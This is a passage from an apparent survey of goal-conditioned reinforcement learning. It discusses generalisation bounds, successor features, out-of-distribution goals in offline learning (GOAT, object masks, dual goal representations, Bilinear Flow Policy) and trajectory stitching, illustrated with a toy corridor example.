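- the expert estimation gap, which is the average disagreement between the surrogate and the real expert on training pairs;
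- the distribution shift d₁, which is twice the total variation distance between the deployment and training distributions over pairs of start state and goal;
- the sample-size term √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ))/(2m)), where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and m is the number of samples.

The multiplier converts disagreement about actions into lost return. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the length of the episode, since an agent that earned R_max at every step would collect R_max/(1 − γ) in total. The other reflects compounding mistakes, because a single wrong action can take the agent to states the expert would never visit and so reduce its reward for the rest of the episode.

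The terms correspond to design choices in the learner. Fitting the data more closely reduces the imitation loss. Weighting by advantage reduces the expert estimation gap. In the relabelled corridor episode, the weighted surrogate went the wrong way from cell 0 about 15% of the time, so its disagreement with the expert in that cell was 0.15. Discarding the wrong move brings this to 0, but a stricter cut-off also discards data, which increases the sample-size term. Hindsight relabelling reduces that term by adding samples, but the statistical result behind the term assumes that samples are independent, and relabelled copies of one episode are not independent.

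The theorem also requires the stable expert described earlier, which does well on all pairs of state and goal. In the corridor, "move towards the goal" is such an expert.

In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the multiplier is 2/0.1² = 200. The total variation distance of 0.5 gives d₁ = 1, so the shift term alone contributes 200, although no policy can earn more than 1. This contribution falls below 1 only if less than 0.25% of the probability moves from one set of goals to another. With 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies in the corridor, reducing the sample-size term's contribution to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 146 million samples.

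Part of this is slack in the proof, and removing it could halve the shift term without further assumptions. More of it comes from translating the shift into disagreement about actions and then multiplying by 200. The regret version of the fixed-policy bound skips this step and gives 0.5 for the same shift, but it assumes the training regret is known, whereas Theorem 3.1 derives it from imitation errors.

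Every term in both bounds is the same for the two corridor policies, because both policies imitate the expert perfectly on the training goals. Yet one policy loses 0.41 and the other loses nothing. The theorem guarantees nothing in the corridor. Its practical value was as a guide to design, since Yang and colleagues used its terms to choose the components of a method that did better than earlier ones on new goals.

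### Why uniform training goals limit the worst shift

A developer usually doesn't know p_deploy and so cannot reduce the shift directly. Yang and colleagues consider the worst case instead. Let X be the set of all pairs of start state and goal, with |X| members, and suppose that users could have any distribution that gives no pair a probability above some cap C, where C is greater than 1/|X|. The developer can reweight the training data but not add to it. Theorem 3.2 states that the uniform distribution then has the smallest worst-case shift, which is

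2(1 − 1/(C|X|))

and that every non-uniform distribution does worse. The reason is that a non-uniform distribution gives some goals less than an equal share, and users might ask for exactly those.

With ten corridor goals and C = 0.2, the users can concentrate on any five goals. Three training distributions compare as follows:

| Training probabilities | Worst choice by users | Shift d₁ |
|---|---|---|
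| 0.1 for every goal | any five goals | 1 |
| 0.15 for right-hand goals, 0.05 for left-hand goals | the five left-hand goals | 1.5 |
| 0.2 for right-hand goals, 0 for left-hand goals | the five left-hand goals | 2 |

Reweighting can turn the second distribution, but not the third, into the first. It multiplies each existing probability by a positive number, so a goal missing from the data still has probability zero. The theorem therefore concerns data that already covers every pair and does not help with new goals.

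The benefit also shrinks as the cap rises. With C = 1, all users might ask for the same goal, and the worst shift under uniform training is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. A developer who knows what users will ask for should train on those goals instead. Uniform training may not be best even for a developer who doesn't know, because the theorem shows that it minimises the worst shift, not the loss, and some goals take more practice than others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes minimising the largest regret directly.

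Uniform goals have a second useful property. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* considers policies that maximise goal sensitivity, which is roughly the return a policy loses if it receives an arbitrary goal instead of the right one. The policy that always moves right has zero sensitivity because it ignores its goal. In the paper's model, maximising sensitivity instead of return lowers the return by at most the difference between the largest and smallest goal probabilities, which is zero when goals are uniform.

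### Distance to the nearest trained task

Total variation distance treats all distinct goals as equally different. If training uses only +4, deployment goals of +5 and −5 are both at distance 1. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) compare the tasks' rewards instead.

They assume that all tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

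r(s,a,s′) = f(s,a,s′) · w

The features f are the same for every task, and the weight vector w defines the task. In one of their examples, a factory's production line stays the same while prices change. The features are the quantities of each product, and w is the list of prices.

The successor features of a policy, ψ^π(s,a), are the expected discounted sum of features when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's action value on any task is ψ^π(s,a) · w. An agent that has stored ψ for an old policy can therefore compute that policy's value on a new task with one dot product.

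Suppose the agent has stored policies that are optimal for tasks w₁ to w_n and then receives a new task w. In each state, it computes the action values of all the stored policies under w and takes the action with the highest value. This is called generalised policy improvement. If the values are exact, the result is at least as good as every stored policy, and it can be better than all of them because it may follow different policies in different states. Theorem 2 of the paper compares it with the best policy for the new task. From any state and first action, the loss is at most

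2/(1 − γ) × (f_max · min over j of ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

where f_max is the largest length of a feature vector and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. Apart from estimation error, the bound on the loss is proportional to the distance to the nearest trained task, and it is zero for a task the agent has already solved. *SF-DQN* (2024) later derived a version with 1 + γ in place of 2, plus an error term that shrinks as training continues. For γ = 0.9, this reduces the constant from 20 to 19.

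With finitely many states and actions, a designer can write any reward in the linear form by creating one feature for each transition that can earn a reward. However, such features may make the bound useless.

The corridor illustrates this if episodes continue after the agent reaches the goal; otherwise the transitions would depend on the task. With one feature per cell, equal to 1 when a move leaves the agent in that cell, each goal is a vector with a single 1, and f_max is 1. Any two goals are √2 apart, so goal +4 is as far from +5 as −5 is. The bound is 20 × √2, or about 28, but no policy can earn more than 10.

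The bound is more useful when the reward reflects distance to the goal. Let x be the cell the agent moves into, and let the reward be −(x − g)² = −x² + 2gx − g². The designer can drop −g², which is the same whatever the agent does. That leaves two features, x² and x. Only the weight on x depends on the goal, so the weights for goals g and g′ are 2|g − g′| apart. Shrinking the x² feature and enlarging its weight to match leaves every reward unchanged and brings f_max close to 5. The bound is then about 200 for neighbouring goals and 2,000 for goals at opposite ends. Possible returns for goal +5 span 1,000, so the bound is informative for a neighbouring goal but useless for the one at the far end. However, this improvement requires a different reward, and distance-based rewards failed in the robot tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues.

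In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues gave a simulated two-joint arm twelve target positions and trained it on four. Its performance on the other eight also improved. But the features were the negated distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had to know the test targets in advance. Each task was again a vector with a single 1, so the bound had the same value for every test target, wherever it lay. The successful transfer therefore supports the method more than it supports the bound's measure of distance between tasks.

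The bound can also guide the choice of training tasks. Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of tasks with balls centred on trained tasks, so that every new task is close to a trained one. Suppose there are three kinds of object, each worth between −1 and 1, and the agent picks up at most one object per step. With γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a trained task within 0.05 of every possible task. A simple cubic grid would need nearly 43,000 trained tasks, and the number rises steeply with each additional kind of object.

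Some later work relaxes the need for well-chosen features. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Occupancy Models*, use random Fourier features, waves of random frequency over the state space that can express a broad class of rewards. They also criticise generalised policy improvement for relying on a fixed set of policies, which limits what the agent can do on a new task. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the analysis to nonlinear rewards, using the largest difference between two tasks' rewards over all states and actions. With a binary reward for reaching the goal, this difference is 1 for any two different corridor goals, so it does not distinguish near goals from far ones either.

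### Smooth rewards and smooth policies

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the distance d to the nearest training task, but without features. It assumes that the rewards of two tasks differ by at most L_R · d and their transition probabilities by at most L_P · d in total variation. The return of any one policy then differs between the tasks by at most L · d, where

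L = L_R/(1 − γ) + γ · L_P · R_max/(1 − γ)²

If only the goal changes, L_P is 0 and the second part disappears. The remaining part follows because a given policy visits the same states on both tasks. It therefore loses at most L_R · d per step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most L_R · d/(1 − γ).

This argument applies only if the policy behaves identically on both tasks. That is reasonable for a policy that chooses actions only from what it has observed so far. But a goal-conditioned policy receives the new goal as an input and may respond to it abruptly, so similar rewards alone do not guarantee similar returns. For example, it might move correctly towards goals +1 to +4 but turn left when it receives +5. An operator could restore the guarantee by giving it +4 instead, but the policy would then aim at the wrong cell.

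*Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) shows that generalisation does not require smooth rewards either. In the corridor, changing the goal from +4 to +5 changes the reward for entering +5 from 0 to 1, but the return of the policy that moves towards the goal falls only from 0.729 to 0.6561. The assumption that performance varies smoothly with the task is therefore weaker, and often more realistic, than the assumption that the reward does. The developer still has to justify the weaker assumption for goals outside the training set.

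*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the successor-feature bound to tasks whose transitions also differ. The new bound reduces to the original one if the transitions are the same. Otherwise it adds a penalty for the mismatch with the best reference task and a second penalty for the worst mismatch among all stored tasks, because any of them might determine the next action. With γ = 0.9, the second penalty has a constant of 1,800, so even a slight difference in transitions can make the guarantee vacuous. In practice the method did better than the bound suggests. On a 3 × 4 grid with step costs and slip probabilities not seen in training, it chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, against 86.7% for an earlier method trained in the same environments.

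### When similar tasks are still hard

The bounds so far limit the loss of a known policy, but finding a policy that works across many tasks can be intractable even when one exists. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies a learner that samples tasks from a distribution and looks for one policy with a high average return. The tasks share their states and actions, last H steps and have total rewards between 0 and 1.

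If rewards differ between tasks by at most ξ_r, and transition distributions by at most ξ_tr, then a policy's return differs between tasks by at most (ξ_r + ξ_tr)H, where H is the episode length. Generalisation is trivial when both differences are much smaller than 1/H, because a good policy for any one task is good for all of them. For a 50-step episode, the rewards would have to differ by much less than 0.02 per step.

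Malik and colleagues then ask what happens when the differences are around 1/H. They define two conditions, both of which limit the differences in rewards and transitions. Weak Proximity also requires a single policy that is nearly optimal for every task from the starting state, while Strong Proximity requires one that is nearly optimal for every task from every state.

Weak Proximity does not guarantee that a good policy can be found with few queries. Theorem 1 constructs tasks with identical, deterministic transitions and a shared policy that is exactly optimal from the start. Each task alone is easy to solve with a linear policy, and the learner may query a simulator at any state. Even so, finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's can take a number of queries that grows as the smaller of |A|^H and 2^d, where |A| is the number of actions, H is the number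 of steps, and d is the number of coordinates that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 coordinates, the smaller term is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The tasks form a tree with a separate branch for each sequence of actions. Only one branch is good for all tasks, but small differences in reward hide it, and solving the tasks individually does not reveal it.

Strong Proximity makes the problem tractable if the tasks also share deterministic transitions and the learner can efficiently estimate the best achievable return from any state. The algorithm in Theorem 2 builds a sequence of actions one at a time. For each step, it samples a batch of tasks, tries every action in each task, and adds the immediate reward to the estimated best return from the next state. It then keeps the action with the highest average. For 50 steps, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence,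 the theorem requires about two million sampled tasks per step, or roughly 100 million in total. This number grows polynomially with the length of the episode instead of exponentially. The difference in rewards does not appear in the error bound, so rewards can vary widely as long as the shared policy remains nearly optimal everywhere.

The five right-hand corridor goals show how the two requirements for a shared policy differ. Always moving right from cell 0 is optimal for all five, as Weak Proximity requires. From cell +3, however, goal +2 requires a move left and goal +4 a move right, so no policy that ignores the goal is good for all five from every cell. Giving the policy the goal as an input removes this conflict, but it also takes the problem outside the setting of Theorem 1, because the learner could then store a separate solution for each training goal, which would not help with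 new goals.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result covers only a toy setting, and they expect the exact condition for tractable generalisation to lie somewhere between the two they define. But their results do show that tasks can be hard to learn together even when they have similar rewards and a common solution.

### What is possible without trying the new task

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two standards of success. A policy is near-optimal in instance if the gap between its return and the best possible return on each task is small on average. It is near-optimal in expectation if its average return is close to that of the best single policy for the whole distribution of tasks. The first standard is stricter because the comparison policy can change from task to task.

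In the corridor with a hidden target at +3 or −3, the best policy that does not know the target's location averages about 0.620, compared with 0.81 for one that does. The first policy therefore has no loss in expectation, but it has a loss in instance of 0.19, which training cannot reduce.

Proposition 3.2 of Ye and colleagues generalises this example with a set of tasks whose best actions conflict. Every policy deployed without interacting with the test task loses at least a fixed amount on at least one task in the set. For some discrete sets, this loss is at least 1/2 on a scale where returns lie between 0 and 1. A developer without such interaction or special knowledge of the tasks can therefore only aim for the best average return. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this conclusion to learning from a fixed set of recorded data, which is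 harder still, and so aims to reduce the average loss.

The impossibility result depends on the agent not knowing which task it faces. A correctly stated goal supplies that information, so the result applies only to unannounced changes. When a new goal is stated correctly, the problem is instead that training may not have taught the policy how to use it.

Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the average standard with a reasonable number of training tasks. That number grows with the logarithm of the size of the policy class and with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted loss. This matches the usual rate in supervised learning.

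They also analyse how much prior training helps when the agent may practise on the test task for K episodes. In some families of tasks, even perfect knowledge of the task distribution cannot reduce the total regret by more than a factor of 16 once K is large enough, because the agent would eventually learn the task anyway. Over fewer episodes, it can reduce regret by more. Their algorithm collects a small set of policies in training, so that for most tasks at least one should be suitable, and eliminates the unsuitable ones at deployment. Its regret grows roughly as √(C·K), where C measures the complexity of the task distribution. Without prior training, regret grows roughly as √(SAHK), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, so prior training helps most when a few policies are enough for a very large environment.

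## Reaching goals that were absent from training

In 2023, Yang and colleagues studied how well policies trained offline reach goals that were absent from their training data, when those goals are stated correctly. They knew of no earlier systematic work on the question.

### Learning from half a circle

The simplest test involves a point moving on a plane. The state and the goal are pairs of coordinates, and each action shifts the point by up to 1 unit in each dimension. For every goal, the optimal rule is to move by the difference between the goal and the current position, up to the maximum step. The training recordings and their goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all around that circle and a second one of radius 20.

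The table gives success rates in per cent for three sets of recordings, averaged over five training runs. In each cell, the first number is for radius 10 and the second is for radius 20.

| Method | 10 expert recordings | 10 noisy recordings | 50 noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 67 / 45 | 29 / 6 | 57 / 10 |
| Imitation with relabelled goals | 72 / 3 | 66 / 12 | 98 / 33 |
| Weighted imitation with relabelled goals | 82 / 40 | 94 / 53 | 96 / 81 |
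| Value learning with relabelled goals | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 16 |
| Pessimistic value learning with relabelled goals | 39 / 1 | 52 / 16 | 84 / 75 |
| GOAT (described below) | 86 / 48 | 94 / 69 | 100 / 92 |

Half of the goals at radius 10 are in the upper half used in training, so a policy can score about 50% at that radius without reaching any new goals. The goals at radius 20 are a harder test because all of them lie beyond the training circle.

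Ordinary value learning has to estimate the values of actions that are missing from the recordings. Some of these estimates are too high, and the policy then chooses the overestimated actions. With ten recordings, ordinary value learning reached no goals. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the pessimistic method in the table, adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones. The penalty keeps the policy close to its data, even when the goal lies elsewhere. After training on the ten expert recordings, the CQL policy stayed in the upper half of the plane when its goal was in the lower half.

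Changing the strength of the penalty did not fix this. Yang and colleagues tried five settings, and the method trained on the expert recordings never reached more than 9% of the goals at radius 20. Broader data helped much more, since the same method reached 75% of those goals after training on fifty noisy recordings.

Weighted imitation also favours recorded actions, but it fits a function from position and goal to action instead of choosing between actions by their estimated values. Here the correct function is very simple, and a network that has learned it from the upper goals can apply it to the lower ones. The training data don't guarantee this, however, and the method still missed most of the goals at radius 20 when it had only ten expert recordings.

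Weighted imitation did better with ten noisy recordings than with ten expert ones, probably because noisy recordings cover more of the plane and the weights suppress most of the bad moves. Plain imitation has no such weights, and its success at radius 20 fell from 45% with expert recordings to 6% with noisy ones.

### The GOAT algorithm

GOAT, short for "Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL", extends weighted imitation. Each training step works as follows:

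1. Draw a batch of recorded moves and relabel them with goals that the agent reached later in the same recording. In most tasks, GOAT relabels every move.
2. Update five value functions, which started from different random parameters.
3. Use the average of the five to compute the advantage A of each recorded action. Give the action a weight of exp(2A), capped at 10.
4. If the advantage is below a cut-off, multiply the weight by 0.05. The cut-off rises during training until, in most tasks, 80% of recent advantages fall below it.
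5. Multiply the weight by a factor u, which is larger when the five value functions disagree more about that state and goal.
6. Adjust the policy to make the recorded actions more probable, in proportion to their weights.

The value functions disagree most where there is little data, so the factor u shifts training towards the uniform mix of goals that minimises the worst-case distribution shift. The correction is mild because u always lies between 0.5 and 1, and can therefore at most double the influence of a rare combination of state and goal relative to a common one. Yang and colleagues also found that samples with a high u tended to have distant goals and actions that the policy imitated poorly.

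One variant trains the value functions with a heavier penalty for overestimates than for underestimates, up to nine times as heavy. A little pessimism helped when it affected only the imitation weights, but adding CQL's penalty to weighted imitation did not help.

### Results on robot tasks

The main benchmark uses a simulated robotic arm and a simulated hand. For most tasks, the team kept only recordings that stayed within one region, such as ones where a box was always on the right side of the table. Nine tasks test the policy inside the training region, and another 17, which the paper calls out-of-distribution (OOD), test it outside that region. Policies attempted 200 random goals per task.

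Adding GOAT's components one at a time gives these average success rates:

| Method | 9 familiar tasks | 17 OOD tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| + relabelled goals | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| + advantage weights | 88.5% | 53.1% |
| + cut-off for low advantages | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| + five value functions and the factor u (GOAT) | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| + stronger penalty for overestimates | 91.2% | 70.9% |

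Advantage weights made the largest difference, adding 24.3 percentage points on the OOD tasks. The components below them in the table added less than 3 points on the familiar tasks but almost 18 on the OOD tasks. A developer who tested only on familiar tasks would have seen little reason to include those components.

Some choices improved success on familiar tasks but reduced it on OOD tasks. Giving more weight to substitute goals that the agent reached soon afterwards raised familiar-task success from 88.1% to 88.4% but lowered OOD success from 62.1% to 59.5%. Making MSG, a pessimistic method, more cautious raised its familiar-task score from 68.5% to 69.9% but lowered its OOD score from 43.1% to 39.4%. CQL scored 68.7% on familiar tasks and 46.5% on OOD tasks.

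The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The best version of GOAT moved the gripper to 99.9% of targets on the unfamiliar left side, but slid a puck to only 25.1% of far targets, compared with 77.4% of near ones. Far targets may be harder to hit, whether or not they appeared in training. Four of the 17 OOD tasks keep the goal in the training region and change only the object's starting position. Without them, the best average falls from 70.9% to about 68%.

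Policies that GOAT had trained only on the right side of the table also learned the left side faster with further practice than policies trained by other methods. However, the team had to tune the uncertainty factor for each group of tasks, and they acknowledge that the best setting was unstable. They compared only learning algorithms and left the choice of goal representation to future work.

### What makes a goal new

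Interpolation means handling goals that lie among the training goals, while extrapolation means handling goals beyond them. A policy trained on corridor goals +1, +3 and +5 has to interpolate to reach +2 and extrapolate to reach −2. But whether a goal lies among the training goals depends on how the designer describes the goal.

Suppose that training episodes start anywhere from 0 to +5 and have goals in the same range. A user then asks the agent to go from 0 to −3. The designer could describe this goal in at least three ways:

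- **A one-hot code** has a separate on/off input for each cell. The input for −3 was always off in training, so the policy has learned nothing about it.
- **The cell's number** is −3, which lies outside the training range of 0 to +5. The policy has to extrapolate.
- **The displacement** from the agent to the goal is also −3, but this is a familiar input, because it occurred whenever the agent had to go from +4 to +1.

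A policy that receives only the displacement has already been trained on the new task. This works because a step to the left has the same effect everywhere in the corridor except at the wall. If the left half contained an obstacle, the policy would also need the obstacle's position as input.

### Marking the target object with a mask

In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) compared three descriptions of the same goal. A simulated robotic arm had to reach for and grasp a particular object on a table, using a camera mounted at the end of the arm. They trained the policy on five objects and held back three others for testing.

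The first description was a one-hot code with eight entries, one for each object. The second was a generic picture of the object. The third was a mask, a black image the same size as the camera view with a white rectangle over the target. The mask changed at every step as the camera moved.

| Goal description | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 13% | 20% |
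| Picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
| Mask | 89% | 90% |

A mask shows new and old objects alike as white rectangles, so the policy receives much the same input for both. A picture of a new object requires the policy to match an unfamiliar shape to something on the table. The one-hot result provides little evidence about generalisation, because that policy had barely learned to grasp the training objects.

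The comparison also favours the mask because it shows where the target is, while the code and the picture only identify it. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving the policy the target's location, which the other policies had to find. The objects appeared in roughly the same places as in training, so the experiment tests new objects but not new locations. The success rates come from the best training run and count contact with one side of the gripper as a grasp.

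The simulator supplied perfect masks for these results. A real robot would need an object detector, and Wang and colleagues tested GroundingDINO, which finds objects from a text description. When a policy trained on perfect masks received the detector's masks instead, it grasped 82% of new objects that were alone on the table. This fell to 79% with one other object present and 67% with two, because the detector sometimes marked the wrong object. A policy trained on the detector's masks succeeded only 21% of the time, even on the training objects.

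The mask therefore moves much of the difficulty from the policy to the detector, which has learned to recognise objects from a much larger collection of images. The mask also suits only goals of the form "grasp this object", because a rectangle around a cup does not indicate which way up the robot should put it down.

### Describing a goal by its distances

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its temporal distance from every state, so the description is derived from the environment instead of chosen by hand. When actions have predictable effects, the temporal distance d\*(s,g) is the fewest steps needed to get from s to g. More generally, it is the number for which γ^d\*(s,g) equals the best achievable value from s, with a reward of 1 for reaching g.

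In the corridor, the descriptions of two goals are:

| Cell | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal +3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance to goal −3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

These numbers are enough to act optimally. The agent compares the cells on either side and moves to the one with the smaller distance. From cell 0 with goal −3, it compares 2 on the left with 4 on the right and goes left. The paper's first theorem is that such a description always contains enough information for an optimal policy, provided the policy also takes the effects of its actions into account. The second is that the description excludes irrelevant details. Two pictures of the same underlying state with different backgrounds have the same distances from every state, so they have the same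 description.

In a large environment, nobody knows all the distances, so the practical method learns to approximate them from recordings. It trains a value function of the form V(s,g) = ψ(s) · φ(g), where ψ and φ are neural networks that convert the state and the goal into vectors. The vector φ(g), which usually has 256 entries, then replaces the original goal as an input to the policy. Any offline algorithm can train that policy.

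On 13 tasks from the OGBench benchmark, the learned description raised the average success rate from 34% to 41% with one training algorithm, from 33% to 39% with a second, and from 20% to 23% with a third. With the first algorithm, success at moving two cubes rose from 35% to 60%, but success at dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot fell from 47% to 31%.

The goal description matched or beat the original goal images on five of seven tasks with camera images. It scored 0% on the other two, both button puzzles, where the original images gave 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues attribute this to how the network combines the images. The network can process the current view and an original goal image together from the first layer, but it can't do this with a separate goal description. When they had the network process the current view and the original goal image separately, success also fell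 to 0%.

These results show that a better description can improve goal-reaching in general. They are weaker evidence about new goals, because the recordings cover much of the same mazes and tables that the tests use. One experiment tested OOD goals directly by adding random noise to the test goals in three environments, and the learned description worked better than the original one. However, adding noise to the description of an ordinary goal is different from choosing a destination that the recordings never reached.

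For a goal absent from the recordings, the exact distances would give the agent everything it needs, but the network φ has learned to approximate them only for recorded goals. If φ extrapolates badly, the policy receives a misleading description of the new goal.

### Combining a demonstrated goal with a familiar difference

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) tests destinations clearly outside the demonstrated range. In one task, a robot pushes an object to a target on a table. The target's horizontal coordinate is between 0 and 0.3 metres in all 200 demonstrations, and between −0.3 and 0 metres in the out-of-distribution test.

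The BFP method expresses each new situation as a training example, called the anchor, plus a difference, called the residual. Suppose the new target is at −0.2. BFP can choose an anchor with a target at 0.1, which leaves a residual of −0.3. The same difference separates the demonstrated targets at 0.3 and 0, so the anchor and the residual both occurred in training, although never together.

The policy must then work out what to do for a new pair of familiar parts. BFP does this by restricting how the two can interact. Each output of its network has the bilinear form

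output = f(residual) · g(anchor)

where f and g produce short vectors. To see why this helps, imagine a table with a row for each residual and a column for each anchor. If f and g are single numbers, every entry is a row number times a column number. A two-by-two table with 2 and 4 in the first row and 3 at the start of the second must then have 6 in the last cell. Longer vectors allow more complicated relationships but require more of the table to be filled in. The rule for the moving point needs only two entries per dimension, before the limit on step size. If a is the displacement to the anchor's goal and δ is the residual, the new displacement is a + δ, which equals (δ, 1) · (1, a).

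The form of BFP also limits how far it can extrapolate. In the pushing task, differences between demonstrated targets range from −0.3 to 0.3. Any target down to −0.3 can therefore be written as a demonstrated target plus one of these differences, but a target at −0.4 cannot. The held-out ranges in the other simulated tasks are within similar limits. The experiments therefore test goals whose coordinates lie outside the demonstrated range, but which are still new combinations of familiar anchors and residuals.

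To work with cameras and human demonstrations, BFP compares images using a vision network pretrained on other data and learns which demonstrations make useful anchors. It also generates actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually transforms them into a short sequence of movements. The bilinear restriction applies to the velocity of this transformation. When people demonstrate two ways of doing a task, such as going left or right around an obstacle, flow matching can reproduce either one, whereas averaging them may produce a path straight into the obstacle.

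Jung and colleagues compared BFP with a standard flow-matching policy and an earlier bilinear method that predicts a single action. They tested five simulated tasks in seven settings and two tasks on a real robot. In the mug task, the robot had to place a mug on a plate in a new position. In the pipette task, it had to insert a pipette into one of 22 unfamiliar positions in a rack, after demonstrations for only ten others. The table shows success on held-out goals.

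| Method | Simulation, exact state | Simulation, cameras | Real robot, mug | Real robot, pipette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flow policy | 43% | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Earlier bilinear method | 86% | 58% | 45% | 34% |
| BFP | 96% | 79% | 51% | 50% |

On familiar goals, BFP succeeded 97% of the time with cameras, both in simulation and on the real robot. The standard policy succeeded 91% of the time in simulation and 85% on the robot, so it had also mostly learned the demonstrated tasks. The real-robot results come from one training run per method, and BFP's 6-point lead over the earlier bilinear method on the mug task is too small to be conclusive. Failures on that task became more common as the plate moved farther from its demonstrated positions. In simulation with cameras, success at moving a ball to a new target fell from 99% to 54% when the ball's starting position also varied.

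A theorem in the paper bounds BFP's error on new goals by a constant times its error on training goals, provided that the bilinear form fits the problem and the residuals at deployment resemble those in training. The constant depends on the problem, so the theorem doesn't give a usable success rate, but it suggests two checks before deployment. The first is to measure prediction error on demonstrations withheld from training. Versions of BFP with low error on these demonstrations also tended to have low error on new goals, but this relationship was unreliable for the standard policy. The second is to compare a new goal's residual with the training residuals, since errors were larger for unfamiliar residuals.

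BFP needs a compact description of the goal, such as coordinates, because it has to subtract one goal from another and get a meaningful result. Such a description cannot by itself explain BFP's advantage, since all the policies in the table received the target's coordinates. For the mug task, separate vision systems located the plate and supplied its position. Jung and colleagues leave image and language goals to future work. An instruction such as "put the mug beside the kettle" would first need to be translated into coordinates.

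## New combinations of start and goal, and longer distances

In a new pairing, the start and the goal both appear in the training data, but no recorded trajectory joins them. To reach the goal, the policy has to combine pieces of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. The same ability could allow a policy trained only on short trips to complete long ones.

### Three rooms

Suppose room B is directly above room A, and room C is to the right of B. The agent can move up or right, but a wall blocks any move to the right from A. Some recordings go from A to B and others go from B to C. A user then asks the agent to go from A to C.

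Because relabelled goals come from later in the same recording, imitation has only two kinds of training example here:

- in A with goal B, move up;
- in B with goal C, move right.

Neither example covers starting in A with goal C, and two simple rules fit both examples. One rule depends only on the state. It moves the agent up in A and right in B, which takes the agent from A to C. The other rule depends only on the goal. It moves the agent up for goal B and right for goal C, so an agent that starts in A with goal C pushes against the wall forever.

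Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, found both rules in trained networks. They trained an imitation method called Decision Transformer ten times on a similar problem with five states. Three of the networks solved the unseen pair because they ignored the goal in the starting state, and the other seven failed because they ignored the state. When the team changed the recordings so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten networks failed. Success on an unseen pair can therefore result from a chance feature of the data.

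### Two averages

Ghugare and colleagues define the problem for recordings that come from several policies, such as different human operators. Each policy produces whole trajectories, and the recordings don't identify which policy produced them. The definition compares two average success rates:

- The training average uses pairs of start and goal that a single data-collecting policy links in one trajectory.
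- The test average uses pairs that a mixture of the policies can link, including pairs that require pieces from several of them.

If β_h is the data-collecting policy with label h, the mixture policy is

β(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) · β_h(a|s)

where p(h|s) is the share of visits to state s that came from policy h. In effect, the mixture picks one of the policies at every step, whereas each recording follows one policy throughout. The difference between the two averages measures combinatorial generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar states and goals.

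In the three rooms, single policies link A to B and B to C, and the mixture also links A to C. The rule that ignores the state averages 100% in training. Its test average is 67% if the three pairs have equal weight, but the actual definition weights pairs by how often the policies produce them.

The mixture visits each state as often as the separate policies do on average, but differs in which states occur together, so counting visits to individual states does not reveal the problem. Ghugare and colleagues prove that some pairs of states can have zero probability in training but positive probability under the mixture, even with unlimited data. The usual statistical guarantees for supervised learning do not cover this change.

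### Learning from more than one recording

Value learning can connect the recordings because its update uses the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the goal is C, the reward for reaching it is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the recordings from B to C, moving right from B reaches C, so that move is worth 1. In the recordings from A to B, moving up from A leads to B, so that move is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the learner stores values in a table that starts at zero, it will move up from A.

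The second update uses goal C with a recording that never reached C, so the learner must choose substitute goals from the whole dataset, not just from later in the same recording. With a neural network, the learner may also overestimate the value of unrecorded actions, such as moving right from A.

Ghugare and colleagues instead add the missing pairs to the imitation data. Given a recorded move and its goal, their method works as follows:

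1. Divide all recorded states into clusters of nearby states before training.
2. Choose a random state from the same cluster as the original goal, to serve as a waypoint.
3. Choose a state that came after the waypoint in the waypoint's own recording.
4. Use that state as the new goal for the original move.

For the move from A to B, the waypoint can be the copy of B at the start of a recording that continues to C. This gives the training example "in A with goal C, move up", which rules out the policy that ignores the state. In the experiments, the method changed each goal with probability one half.

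The method assumes that nearby states are about equally easy to reach. If a cluster contained points on both sides of a thin wall, the new example could describe an impossible trip. Each replacement also joins only two recordings.

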